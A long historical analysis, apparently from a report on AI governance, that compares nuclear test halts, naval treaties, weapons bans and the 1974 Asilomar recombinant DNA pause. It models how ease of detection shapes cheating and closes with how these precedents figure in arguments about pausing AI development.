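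By the same reasoning, a lack of need to test does not explain China's restraint well. China has tested far less than the United States and is expanding its arsenal quickly, so it had the most to learn from further tests of the five. Yet in thirty years nobody has credibly accused it of a test that the network should have identified. The risk of detection and of American tests in response probably restrained China more than satisfaction with its old data did.

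The American accusations fit this reading whether or not they are true. If China and Russia did test, they kept the explosions small or muffled, which limited what they could learn. If they did not, they held back even where they had a fair chance of going undetected, which makes lack of need a more persuasive explanation for their restraint too. All the disputed tests are tiny, but this is to be expected, because an accusation about a large one would have been disproved within hours.

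Neither explanation applies to India, Pakistan or North Korea. They wanted the world to know that their bombs worked, and seismometer readings helped prove it.

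## A pause by scientists: recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments that involved joining pieces of DNA. No government had ordered the pause, and nobody would inspect the laboratories. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground, these experiments produced nothing an outsider could detect.

Scientists usually put the spliced molecule, recombinant DNA, into a bacterium on a small ring of DNA called a plasmid. The bacterium then copies the recombinant DNA each time it divides.

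### From one man's halt to a general one

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, first paused his own experiment. In 1971 he was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the controversy that followed.

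Splicing soon became much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) combined plasmids using an enzyme that leaves cut DNA with "sticky" ends. Other laboratories asked for plasmids, and some were planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Berg was shocked, and because his one-sided halt had restrained nobody else, he sought a mutual one.

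Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists "throughout the world" to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such strains did not already carry, or combinations of resistance not found in nature
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

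Their main worry was that *E. coli* might pass new genes to other bacteria, with unpredictable effects. They acknowledged that they were acting on potential risks, with little experimental evidence. They asked only that scientists think carefully before doing experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They set no end date for the halt, which was to last until scientists better understood the hazards or had a way to contain them. An international meeting early in 1975 would review the question. The halt lasted seven months.

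### The meeting

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers, officials and company researchers. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

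James Watson, who had signed the July letter, now called for ending the halt without adopting the detailed restrictions that one panel was proposing. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might be liable for a laboratory accident and which government agencies might step in. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

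The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning a large majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, had signed the original letter.

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based mainly on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as an airlock, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

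| Estimated risk | Some of the precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria |
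| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Adding drug resistance to the more virulent human germs |
| Too high for now | Deferred | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs |

The end of the pause therefore brought more rules for some scientists. Those putting mammalian DNA into bacteria had previously been asked only to think carefully first, but now they needed a specially equipped laboratory. DNA from the most dangerous germs became off limits, and toxin genes remained so. However, scientists could now work with DNA from animal viruses, which they had been asked in the July letter to leave alone.

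### From a statement to guidelines

An NIH advisory committee met within a day of the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976.

The 1976 NIH guidelines turned out to be stricter than necessary. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, but NIH did not relax the rules substantially until the end of 1978. One reason, according to LeRoy Walters, a former member of the committee, was that the guidelines had no clear procedure for changing them. The rules also slowed research on the risks by restricting many of the experiments that would have shown how great they were.

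By about 1982 the committee had largely finished the task foreseen at Asilomar, and local institutions handled what little oversight remained. Walters estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. None of the feared disasters occurred.

### Did scientists keep the pause?

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for an American bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the voluntary pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". This stronger claim is hard to prove, because nobody was checking and a graduate student could have made a forbidden plasmid and thrown it away by the next morning.

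Still, there are good reasons to think few people cheated. Academic scientists do experiments to publish them, and anyone who published a deferred experiment would have revealed the violation. The field was small enough that the leading researchers knew one another, and they depended on each other for enzymes and plasmids. Some gave up work they had already started. Roy Curtiss, a bacteriologist in Alabama, promised to stop making new plasmids of the first type and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for stricter limits.

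But concern for reputation had not always been enough to make scientists comply. A few years earlier, an NIH virologist named Andrew Lewis worried about sharing hybrid viruses that contained SV40 genes. NIH began to supply them only to outside scientists who signed an agreement on precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. In 1939 a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission, for fear that Nazi Germany would use it. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway.

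The 1974 pause was less of a burden than either of these. It was short and left most of molecular biology alone, and many of those affected were worried about the risks themselves. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have tolerated heavier or less flexible restrictions for long, particularly as the risks came to look more speculative and the rewards grew.

The pause itself carried no formal penalty, but after February 1975 NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke its rules, and federal grants paid for most American work on recombinant DNA. Scientists also feared that a scandal would lead to stricter controls. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a temporary ban, and members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over several years, though none became law.

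### Breaches of the later guidelines

The best-known breach happened at UCSF in early 1977, during a race with a Harvard team and others to copy the insulin gene. The NIH committee had provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but nobody was supposed to use it until the NIH director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher from Germany, heard about the approval at third hand by telephone and used the plasmid. He copied the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene copied this way. A colleague used the same plasmid for the rat growth hormone gene.

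Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent, but his chronology suggests it was so only at first. Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, and he confirmed on 2 March that he had the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head had discussed the matter with the deputy director of NIH. The team then copied the gene again with a permitted plasmid and announced its success in May without mentioning the first attempt.

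The public learned of the breach at the end of September from a report in the journal *Science*. The breach endangered nobody, since pBR322 was safer than the plasmid that replaced it. The delay matters more, because Congress was considering tougher laws that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks prompt disclosure might have changed the outcome. That risk gives scientists who police themselves a reason to keep quiet about breaches when outsiders most want to know about them.

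The other known breach was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told the patients and his collaborators that he would not use recombinant DNA. His university's review committee rejected the proposed treatment the day after he finished. Cline had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach a report of his misconduct to new grant applications.

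In both cases NIH had jurisdiction because federal money was involved. It had no such authority over private companies, but they generally followed the guidelines. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the committee their plans for large-scale production. They had good reason to cooperate while Congress was still deciding whether to regulate them.

Genentech benefited from the way the rules were written. Its team built its human insulin gene from chemicals, and the guidelines restricted synthetic DNA much less than DNA taken from human cells. Its Harvard rivals had to take their human DNA to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978, and Genentech finished first. Genentech acted lawfully and might have finished first anyway, but this is a clearer case of a competitor gaining from restraint than anything that happened during the pause itself.

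### What the Soviet Union could have gained

Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, according to the list of participants in Fredrickson's history. At the end of the meeting, one of them said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the delegation were involved in the secret Soviet biological weapons program. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) makes the same charge but counts three delegates. Neither article describes what each man did for the program. Two of the five came from the Moscow institute directed by Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who had pressed the Soviet leadership to apply the new biology to weapons.

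The organisers had left weapons off the agenda. "We didn't discuss biological warfare," Berg said later in an interview quoted in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (2026). David Baltimore, another organiser, recalled that they had "somewhat naively" believed that every country was keeping to the treaty.

The experiments that Western scientists had deferred would have interested a weapons program. Antibiotic resistance makes an infection harder to treat, and a toxin gene could make a harmless germ deadly. A Soviet laboratory that ignored the pause could have worked on both while the leading Western laboratories held back.

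Seven months of this would probably have made little difference. The Soviet program predated the pause, and its biologists still had to learn techniques that Boyer and Cohen had already published. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes years of Soviet effort to create a "chimera", a virus with genes from two or more organisms. In 1990 the Soviet stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains.

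The United States also lost no weapons through the pause, because it had already given up its biological arsenal. The scientists who paused their work were studying genes and tumours. If they had continued, they would have published their results, and Soviet weapons scientists could have read them. The pause may therefore have slowed the Soviet program very slightly.

The Asilomar conference may have helped the Soviet visitors more than the pause did. They heard three days of technical talks by the people who had invented the methods, and the participants promised to make safer bacteria and plasmids freely available to all interested researchers. These talks and materials would have been an easy way for the Soviet weapons program to catch up, but there is no evidence that it benefited from them.

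### Later pauses in biology

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 they and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, which ended up lasting a year. Nobody is known to have broken it, and research resumed in 2013 after several governments reviewed their safety rules. But the two teams had finished their most controversial experiments before the halt began, and they published the results while it was in force.

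The next halt came in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch. NIH later let some of the affected projects continue, and it lifted the halt in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing proposals was ready. The government could enforce the halt through its own grants, but laboratories with other sources of money were free to continue.

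In 2015 scientists called for a halt to editing the DNA of human embryos in ways that future generations would inherit. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, went against that call and in 2018 announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, which he had altered to make them resistant to HIV. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts this as a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it.

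He Jiankui had broken Chinese regulations, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, so this was not a case of China exploiting Western restraint. His case resembles Cline's, and both fit Cook-Deegan's conclusion that research pauses generally work well but that isolated individuals may violate them. After the gene-edited babies were born, some scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on such pregnancies, while others thought a moratorium would not help. Scientists have not reached the kind of agreement they reached at Asilomar, partly because the dispute is about ethics as well as safety.

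The most recent appeal concerns "mirror life", which does not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and mirror life would be built from their mirror images. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards mirror life, warned that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged others not to create them. Scientists have given up little by holding back so far, since no laboratory is known to be able to make such a bacterium, and this restraint will be harder to maintain if one can.

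In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the original conference's fiftieth anniversary, and mirror life was among the subjects they discussed. Cobb, a historian of genetics who took part, reports that they reached no single conclusion. They published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about a tenth of the participants. These included appeals to reject biological weapons and to stop treating mirror life as inevitable. The most detailed of them proposed rules for using artificial intelligence in biotechnology.

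The participants barely discussed gain-of-function research, although the organisers had proposed it as a topic, and they did not debate the editing of human embryos. Cobb thinks the 1975 meeting succeeded partly because it had one limited aim that a vote could settle. He also concludes from the later debates that the decision whether to develop a technology needs to come before large financial interests depend on it. In 1975 money had only begun to enter the field. A few weeks before the first meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and UCSF were seeking a patent on gene splicing. Cobb believes that if the news had come out then, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

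## What separates the pauses that held from those that failed

The 1974 pause held even though a biologist could have broken it secretly without being caught. Governments have a worse record. They broke, or are accused of breaking, most of the promises they could break undetected, and mostly kept those where a breach would have been detected within days.

### The cases side by side

The table is in rough order from the most visible breaches to the least. Three rows are one-sided halts, which the rival could not violate because it had promised nothing.

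| Commitment | One-sided or mutual | Would a breach show? | Time to detection | What a rival could gain | What the rival did | Restrained side worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of battleships, 1922–36 | Mutual | Yes | Months | Little before others replied | Kept the cap, built around it with cruisers, left on notice | Probably not |
| American halt to open-air tests, 1963 | One-sided | Yes | Hours to days | Another test series | Signed a treaty | No |
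| Ban on open-air tests, since 1963 | Mutual | Yes | Hours to days | Little, since underground tests gave most of the data | Kept it and tested underground | No |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | One-sided | Yes, except for small tests | Hours to days | 18 months of test results | Kept testing | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| Test halt, 1958–61 | Mutual | Only for larger tests | Hours, or never | About eight months' lead in open-air testing | Resumed openly, breaking a promise | Briefly |
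| Test halts since 1992 | Mutual | Above about 500 tons | Hours, or never | Little from very small tests | China finished its series, then stopped; Washington alleges small Chinese and Russian tests | Probably not |
| Weight of warships, 1922–36 | Mutual | Hardly | Years | Ships 10 to 50 percent heavier | Broke the limit | Slightly |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, since 1991 | Mutual | Hardly | Still in dispute | Some extra warheads | Mostly complied; Washington alleges a breach | Probably not |
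| American chemical weapons halt, 1969–87 | One-sided | Hardly | About 20 years for the new nerve agents | A bigger stockpile and new agents | Kept producing | Somewhat |
| Biological weapons ban, 1975–91 | Mutual | Hardly | 5 years to strong suspicion, 14 to proof | An arsenal with no clear use | Broke it in secret | Mainly in its defenses |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Mutual | Only on publication | Months, or never | A head start in research | Kept it, as far as anyone knows | No |

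The most useful comparisons are between cases that involve the same government. From 1975 to 1991, the Soviet Union kept the ban on open-air nuclear tests but broke the ban on biological weapons, while facing the same rival. Under the naval treaties, Japan kept to its limit on the number of battleships, which anyone could count, but lied about what its ships weighed. Both governments kept the promise that outsiders could check. Visibility was not the only difference, though, because the Soviet Union could lawfully test underground instead of in the open air but had no lawful substitute for biological weapons.

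Two facts about the first test halt do not fit this pattern. Khrushchev ended it as visibly as he could because he wanted the West to notice, and detection deters only governments that want to hide what they are doing. The Soviets also probably held no secret tests in 1959 or 1960, although American experts thought that small ones would have gone undetected.

### How slow detection raises temptation

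In the Arden and Brell example, each side gets 3 points a period while both hold back and 1 while both race, and a side that cheats unseen gets 4. Brell can keep the pause forever or start cheating now. If it cheats, Arden notices after *L* periods, and both sides race from then on. Brell values a point next period at *d* times a point now, so if *d* is 0.9, a point two periods away is worth 0.81 points now.

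Keeping the pause is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 4 points in each of the first *L* periods, worth 4(1 − *d*^*L*)/(1 − *d*) in total, and 1 point in every later period, worth *d*^*L*/(1 − *d*). After multiplying everything by (1 − *d*), keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*^*L*) + *d*^*L* = 4 − 3*d*^*L*

or, rearranged, when *d*^*L* ≥ 1/3.

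The last column of this table shows the same calculation for a breach worth 10 points a period instead of 4, which changes the condition to *d*^*L* ≥ 7/9.

| Periods before detection (*L*) | Lowest *d* at which restraint pays | Lowest *d* if cheating brings 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Suppose each period is a year and Brell's *d* is 0.9. Brell keeps the pause if Arden would catch it cheating after five years, but cheats if Arden would take fifteen. The Soviet Union had been violating the biological weapons treaty for about fourteen years when Pasechnik defected.

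Patience is only part of what *d* measures. Even a patient government acts as if its *d* were low when it expects the pause to collapse next year, because it has little future cooperation to lose.

The calculation also holds only if Arden responds once it knows. If Brell still gets 3 points a period after it is exposed, Brell never gains from restraint, however quickly Arden finds out. Something close to this happened with biological weapons. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States protested in private and did not resume making such weapons themselves.

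### Advantage, time horizons and concealment

McDonnell concludes that rival powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks, and to keep cooperating, when neither side cares much about relative gains, policymakers take a long view, and cheating is hard to conceal. In the sum above, relative advantage determines the payoffs, *d* is the time horizon, and *L* is concealment.

Relative advantage is hard to use to predict whether a pause will hold, because officials who agree on the facts can disagree about who would gain from a pause. In March 1958 the American deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, wrote that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that further testing would probably narrow the gap. He still thought a halt would put the United States at a "distinct disadvantage" unless it came with inspections and wider measures. That August Eisenhower's science adviser,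 James Killian, argued that a pause would help the United States because it was ahead. The Panofsky panel's findings three years later mostly supported Killian.

Time horizons seem to have mattered less than McDonnell's theory implies. By February 1959 the State Department no longer expected the Soviets to sign an acceptable treaty. Douglas Dillon, a senior official there, told a White House meeting that "propaganda has now moved into the ascendency", and that the aim was to avoid blame when the talks failed. McDonnell warns about this kind of short-term thinking, yet the halt lasted another two and a half years.

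The ease of hiding violations fits the outcomes in the table better than any other factor. It also explains part of the failure in 1961. Nobody caught the Soviets testing in secret, but the fear that they might kept the two sides from agreeing on a treaty, which left only a halt that either government could end overnight.

The 1958 halt is one of the three cases from which McDonnell drew his conclusions, so it is not an independent test of them. His example of a failure is Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, which the Soviets rejected within two weeks. The third case, which he treats as a success, is a private understanding in the mid-1960s about nuclear weapons in NATO. It kept West Germany from getting its own bomb without changing the balance between the superpowers.

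### Inspections that reveal too much

Brell could remove the temptation by letting in enough inspectors for Arden to spot any cheating at once. Then *L* would be zero, *d*^*L* would equal 1, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the value of *d*. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments seldom allow such inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to reassure one side without exposing the other, and sometimes no level of access does both.

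In their model, two rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, even over a weapon that would be decisive and quick to build. Monitoring could then be perfect, and a cheater would gain no head start that it wouldn't also have had without the deal. The strength of the temptation to cheat matters only because governments have other secrets to protect, which keeps monitoring imperfect.

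Coe and Vaynman find support for this between the world wars. The naval powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its own stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to see "the bareness of the cupboard" while it was relying on a British guarantee. The Americans worried that inspections would show Japan how weakly they had defended the Philippines.

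The theory fits the treaty's limits on the number of battleships better than its limits on their weight. Navies could count their rivals' ships from outside but could not monitor their weight, and rivals cheated on weight. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought it would easily notice any large excess without inspections, but Japan's carriers and Germany's battleships later showed that it was wrong.

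Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness clearly illustrates the trade-off. The biological weapons treaty fits the theory less well, because both superpowers signed it even though outsiders could not monitor the ban. This is probably because the theory describes agreements that both sides intend to keep, and a government that plans to cheat has no reason to refuse a treaty without inspectors.

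A government may obstruct inspectors even when it is not cheating. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

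Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. For the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept these on their own territory. The two sides settled on more limited inspections and a sensor at one Soviet missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

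### Weapons that look like something else

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classified 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy rely on them. It also studied 29 episodes in which states limited these technologies or considered doing so. A warship is easy to tell from a freighter, but a fermentation tank for anthrax may look just like one for vaccine. Widespread use makes inspections riskier, because inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

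Prospects for arms control are worst when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place five technologies in it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since about 1970. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as badly flawed because nobody could verify it. The biological ban is also the worst failure in the table.

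Nuclear testing fits the theory less neatly, because a small underground test resembles an earthquake or a mine blast rather than a civilian product. The recombinant DNA pause does not fit at all. Biologists kept it even though a forbidden plasmid looked like any other and they all used the same methods. But the theory concerns armed states that fear one another, and the biologists mostly feared their own experiments.

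The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972, and there are at least two explanations for the change. Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute it to better spy satellites. In another paper, Vaynman and Volpe reply that the rockets had changed, since military missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both developments probably helped, but two negotiations are too few to separate their effects.

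A clear rule also helps, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of past weapons limits from another Washington research institute. The ban on open-air tests is clear, while applying the biological treaty requires judging how much anthrax a vaccine laboratory needs. But a clear rule is not enough. Several navies ignored the precise 35,000-ton limit on battleships because nobody could weigh a rival's ships.

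### Promises that cost little

Pauses may hold mainly when they require little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that governments choose what to attempt, so a good record of compliance may only mean that they signed easy treaties. They compare this to a school board member who is delighted that her district's orchestra makes no more mistakes than the next district's after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals, but overlooks that it may now be playing easier music.

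Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to violate them, so they need heavier punishment. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can enforce a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent.

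One study argues that the arms treaties of the 1970s were mostly shallow. SALT II, signed in 1979, let each superpower's total of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both had planned anyway. The study calls the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and notes that it also had the most violations. Some of the study's evidence is shaky, since it counts the battleship Yamato among the problems even though Japan started building the ship after the treaty had expired.

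Much of the table supports the view that governments keep pauses that require little of them. The United States gave up germ weapons that it did not greatly value, and the 1963 treaty left both superpowers free to test underground. The 1958 halt required more and lasted less than three years. But the battleship holiday was also demanding, at least for Japan and the United States, which scrapped ships already under construction, and both kept it. China's halt since 1996 looks demanding too, because China had more to learn from testing than its rivals did. A demanding pause gives a government a reason it might want to cheat, but visibility better explains whether it did.

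Transparency deters cheating mainly because discovery may provoke a response. American officials knew or suspected some of Japan's naval violations, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding. Downs and colleagues recall the title of Fred Iklé's 1961 article on this problem, "After Detection—What?"

### The character of the rival

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues, more simply, that dictatorships opposed to the West usually break arms limits once keeping them becomes "inconvenient". The worst violators in the table were indeed dictatorships. American breaches, such as the overweight carriers Lexington and Saratoga, were minor by comparison.

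But the Soviet Union was a hostile dictatorship throughout, and it kept the ban on open-air nuclear tests for 28 years while breaking the ban on biological weapons for 16. The character of its government cannot explain why it kept one and broke the other. "Inconvenient" is also too vague to predict much, because one can say afterwards that any limit a dictatorship kept suited it.

Dictatorship probably matters more because of the secrecy it allows. The Soviet government could close Sverdlovsk to foreigners and keep autopsy results from the world for thirteen years, which would have been very hard in a country with a free press. Coe and Vaynman add that a closed state has more to fear from inspectors, because its economic troubles and internal quarrels are also secret. On this view, authoritarian rivals are dangerous partners mainly in agreements that depend on their honesty.

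### Does a pause store up a burst?

Critics of pauses worry that rivals will only postpone the dangerous activity and then do more of it at once. The history of nuclear testing gives this worry some support. These are the usual tallies of tests above and below ground.

| | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 |
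| Soviet Union | 9 | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 |
| Britain | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 55 | 116 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 177 |

The three powers averaged 68 tests a year from 1956 to 1958 and about 62 a year from 1959 to 1962, including the two years without tests. By that measure, the burst of testing after the halt offset nearly all of the reduction during it. But the result depends on the baseline. The 1958 figure is unusually high because all three powers were hurrying to test before the halt. McDonnell notes that Eisenhower expanded that year's Pacific series for this reason. The average for 1956 and 1957 was only 44, and on that baseline the three powers tested more than if they had continued at the same rate. However, testing was growing quickly before anyone planned a halt, and if that growth would otherwise have continued, the halt prevented a great many tests.

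The burst of testing had causes besides the halt. Khrushchev resumed testing during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy answered the Soviet series with one of his own, and the Cuban missile crisis came in the middle of the 1962 tests.

The effect of a testing backlog is easier to see after the Soviet halt of 1985 to 1987, because that halt ended while relations with the United States were improving. In the first months after resuming, the Soviets tested nearly twice as often as they had just before stopping, so a backlog can speed up testing for a while. But by the usual tallies they held only 23 tests in 1987, compared with 27 in 1984, and fewer still in each later year, so they never made up the tests they had missed. The much steeper jump in testing in 1961 followed a halt twice as long, but it probably owed more to the Berlin crisis and the arms race than to postponed work.

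Shipbuilding also surged when the naval treaties expired. Britain had not laid down a battleship since 1922, and in 1937 it laid down five. But armies and air forces also grew rapidly in those years, though the treaties had never limited them. This suggests that the main cause was fear of Germany, Italy and Japan. Italy and Germany had also started new battleships before the treaties ran out. The pause mostly affected when ships were built, since the replacements Britain had put off all came due at once.

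### What so few cases can show

The table's eleven cases are too few for us to choose firmly among this many explanations, and they are not independent, because the United States or the Soviet Union appears in almost all of them. The possible causes also tend to occur together. For example, open-air tests were easy to detect and also had a good substitute, so we cannot tell from the table how the ban would have fared with only one of those advantages.

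The table also leaves out every pause that governments discussed but never agreed to. The superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, and Vaynman and Volpe blame verification problems. Because the table includes only pauses that governments had judged worth trying, it probably makes restraint look easier than it is.

Studies with more cases face a similar problem. Most of those on arms control are about the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

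In the most careful of these studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a non-member 6.65 percent. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about 11 percent of members and 50 percent of non-members would pursue them in that time.

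The difference is large, but the treaty may not have caused all of it. A country with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by joining, and one that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to hide it. The researchers can match countries only on what they can observe. CSIS notes that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result, which it considers strong evidence, though not proof, that the treaty worked.

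Political scientists have had the same argument about treaties in general. In a debate over an International Monetary Fund rule, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) asked whether states comply because they signed or because of the conditions that led them to sign. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), contends that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and also keep them complying when their interests change.

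Where statistics are inconclusive, CSIS recommends detailed histories, which can sometimes show what a government wanted before it signed an agreement. The decrees that might show this for the Soviet decision on biological weapons in 1971 are still secret.

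## How these cases are used in arguments about pausing AI

Writers on AI cite the Biological Weapons Convention for opposite purposes. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with more than 300 prominent supporters, lists it among the treaties "proving that cooperation is possible" between hostile powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a warning, because the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale and it gave nobody the right to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg argue at length that China would cheat on an AI agreement but never mention the Soviet germ program, which would be their best example.

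Hardly anyone writing about AI cites the nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and mentions neither that halt nor the later test bans. Yet few precedents look more like a proposed AI pause, since rival governments stopped a key step in developing a weapon while they tried to negotiate a permanent agreement.

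### The claim that a rival will exploit a pause

Dodge and Hochberg think China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They think China knows that American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party could let Chinese ones ignore the rules. They cite Versailles, the Soviet record on arms treaties, and Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

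They call Soviet compliance "extremely poor". That is fair for biological weapons and for the radar that violated the treaty on missile defences, but the Soviet Union also kept the ban on open-air nuclear tests for 28 years. They also leave out China's record on nuclear testing, which is more relevant to their argument than the Soviet record. China stopped testing only after finishing its test series, which fits their view that Beijing accepts limits only when they suit it. Its restraint since 1996 is harder for them to explain, unless someone proves the American charge that China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020.

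The argument that a pause would help China because it is behind assumes that China would cheat. If both sides really stop, the leader keeps its lead, as the Panofsky panel expected of a nuclear test halt in 1961. Governments that are behind tend to object to this. Hatz reports one study's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object to an AI pause on the same grounds.

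Atoms for Peace is a weaker example because it was a program for spreading a technology. Vermeer agrees that it probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but notes that it also produced much of the system that now restrains them. According to the article, Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the part that contains this example.

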